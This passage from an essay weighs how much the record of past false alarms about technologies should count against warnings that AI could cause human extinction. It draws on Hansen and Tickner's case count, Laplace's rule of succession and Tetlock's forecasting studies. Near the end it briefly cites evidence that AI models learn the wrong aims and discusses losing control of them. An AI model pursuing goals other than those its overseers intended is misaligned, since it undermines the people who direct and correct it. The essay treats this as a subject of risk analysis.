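The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects cases of ignored dangers. Doctors reported radiation injuries in 1896. A clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. The editors chose cases in which people had failed to act, so the book cannot show how often warnings turn out to be right.

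### A count of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), published in the agency's second volume. They gathered 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation, most of them from four publications. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later became highly confident that the risk did not exist.

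| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy brought a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

Swine flu is the closest of the four to a warning of mass death. In January 1976 a new virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain recorded until then had led to a major epidemic. The government vaccinated 40 million Americans, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccinations caused some deaths. Yet a false alarm can come from sound reasoning, and Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what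 scientists knew.

Hansen and Tickner's total of four false alarms is low largely because they count only alarms that led to regulation. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the total to 15, still well below the 28 real risks. That would be too many, since one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox complained in 2007 that the criteria in an earlier version of the study could class a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

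They conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their sample is too narrow to support that, because they started from a list of alleged false alarms rather than from all the warnings governments received. The sample does show that critics of regulation are often too quick to call a warning false. None of the 88 cases concerns overpopulation, nuclear war or human extinction, so they are only indirect evidence about AI warnings.

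### The reference class decides the answer

A reference class is the set of past cases from which one estimates how often a new case of the same kind will turn out true. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for making such estimates. It assumes that, before anyone has seen a case, every possible success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

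(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If every past warning failed, this becomes 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The table applies the rule to several classes that might include AI.

| Reference class | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten failed warnings about technology | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Fifty failed warnings about technology | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real risks and false alarms | 28 of 32 | 88% before the rule, 85% after it |
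| Other human species that died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared | 4 of 4 | 83% |

Someone worried about AI might choose the reference class in the last row, because it concerns what happens to a species when a more capable one arrives. Neanderthals and at least three other human species were alive within the past 100,000 years and none survives, though researchers disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* caused their extinction. This is not a good enough reason to believe the 83% figure, and the 8% and 2% figures are not much more reliable.

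The number of failures depends on how you count them. Fallout, cobalt bombs and nuclear winter could be three failed warnings or a single warning about nuclear war. Counting them separately lowers the estimate for AI without any new evidence about AI. They may not be failures at all, because the war that would test them hasn't happened. Events have clearly contradicted perhaps four of the eight or so dangers on Landau-Taylor's list before AI. Counting four failures instead of eight raises Laplace's estimate from 10% to 17%.

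The rule also starts from a strange assumption. With no past cases, it gives every warning a 50% chance of coming true, however implausible the warning is. Suppose someone starts at 1% instead, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier cases. A record of false alarms would hardly change their estimate. Ten would lower it to 0.9%, and fifty to 0.7%.

An extinction warning that came true would leave nobody to record it, so every extinction warning on record has yet to come true. This excuses only failed predictions of extinction, which are fewer than defenders of the AI warnings sometimes suggest. Baldwin and Ehrlich predicted collapse or mass death, which would have left many witnesses, so their failures do count against later predictions on that scale.

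In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that using the past to dismiss the risk from AI "stands on shaky ground", because AI's progress is exponential and unpredictable. If they are right, people who fear AI also have to give up some of their own historical comparisons, such as the fate of the Neanderthals.

### Doomsters and boomsters

The past may be a better guide to forecasters than to technologies. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political and economic predictions from experts, eventually gathering about 28,000. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes his description of the least accurate experts, who organised their thinking around one big idea. Some were "environmental doomsters", convinced that the world was running out of everything, and others were "cornucopian boomsters" who, much like Simon,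 were convinced that people could find an affordable substitute for anything. Tetlock called both kinds hedgehogs, after a Greek saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing. They did no better than random guessing, and worse on longer-range forecasts.

The experts Philip Tetlock called foxes drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily than those he called hedgehogs. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate, but only slightly better than always predicting no change. Statistical models beat both groups, according to Cato Unbound, but these models need past cases to learn from, and there are none for superintelligence.

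Tetlock found that optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate, so a warning shouldn't be marked down for being gloomy. His results do give reason to distrust people who are certain and who fit everything into one theory, whom he called hedgehogs. When events went against them, they would tell him, "Just wait." Ehrlich defended his timing in a similar way. This standard counts against Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain, and against Pessimists Archive, which declares him "Utterly, utterly wrong".

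In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. He also said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If that holds for technology, which he did not test, a date such as 2027 deserves more doubt than the claim that AI will eventually surpass people. He added that broadcasters prefer confident guests to careful ones. The warnings people remember are therefore probably more extreme than those most experts gave, so any list of famous failures makes experts as a group look worse than they deserve.

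Most of Tetlock's forecasts covered five years or less. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored a smaller set from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. One of their hypotheses was that specialists raise false alarms, since an expert on the spread of nuclear weapons has a career interest in finding it alarming. But the specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, though no better at predicting border changes. Their advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022. The study was small and the forecasters had little time to think, but it is some evidence against dismissing people's warnings because they specialize in the danger.

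### How much should the record move a reader?

The record of past false alarms matters most to someone who knows nothing else. A reader who has heard only that some scientist calls a new technology a threat to civilisation can reasonably start with an estimate of a few per cent or less, then revise it using evidence about the technology. If that evidence is ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, a starting estimate of about 2% should rise to about 16%, and one of about 8% to about 48%. The evidence multiplies the odds by ten, whereas counting fifty past failures instead of ten changes them less than fivefold. Landau-Taylor himself says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology can destroy more now than it could in 1918.

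For AI, there is strong evidence of growing ability, some evidence that models learn the wrong aims, and very little evidence that losing control of them would kill everyone. Past false alarms should therefore count most against that last step. Ehrlich and others made the same kind of mistake when they treated the worst outcome as settled. False alarms should also count more against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty than against Hubinger's figure of just above 10%. A reader who reached 10% by studying the evidence might fairly lower it somewhat, because the people who supplied that evidence may exaggerate as earlier forecasters did, but lowering it a hundredfold, to 0.1%, would require an argument about AI itself.
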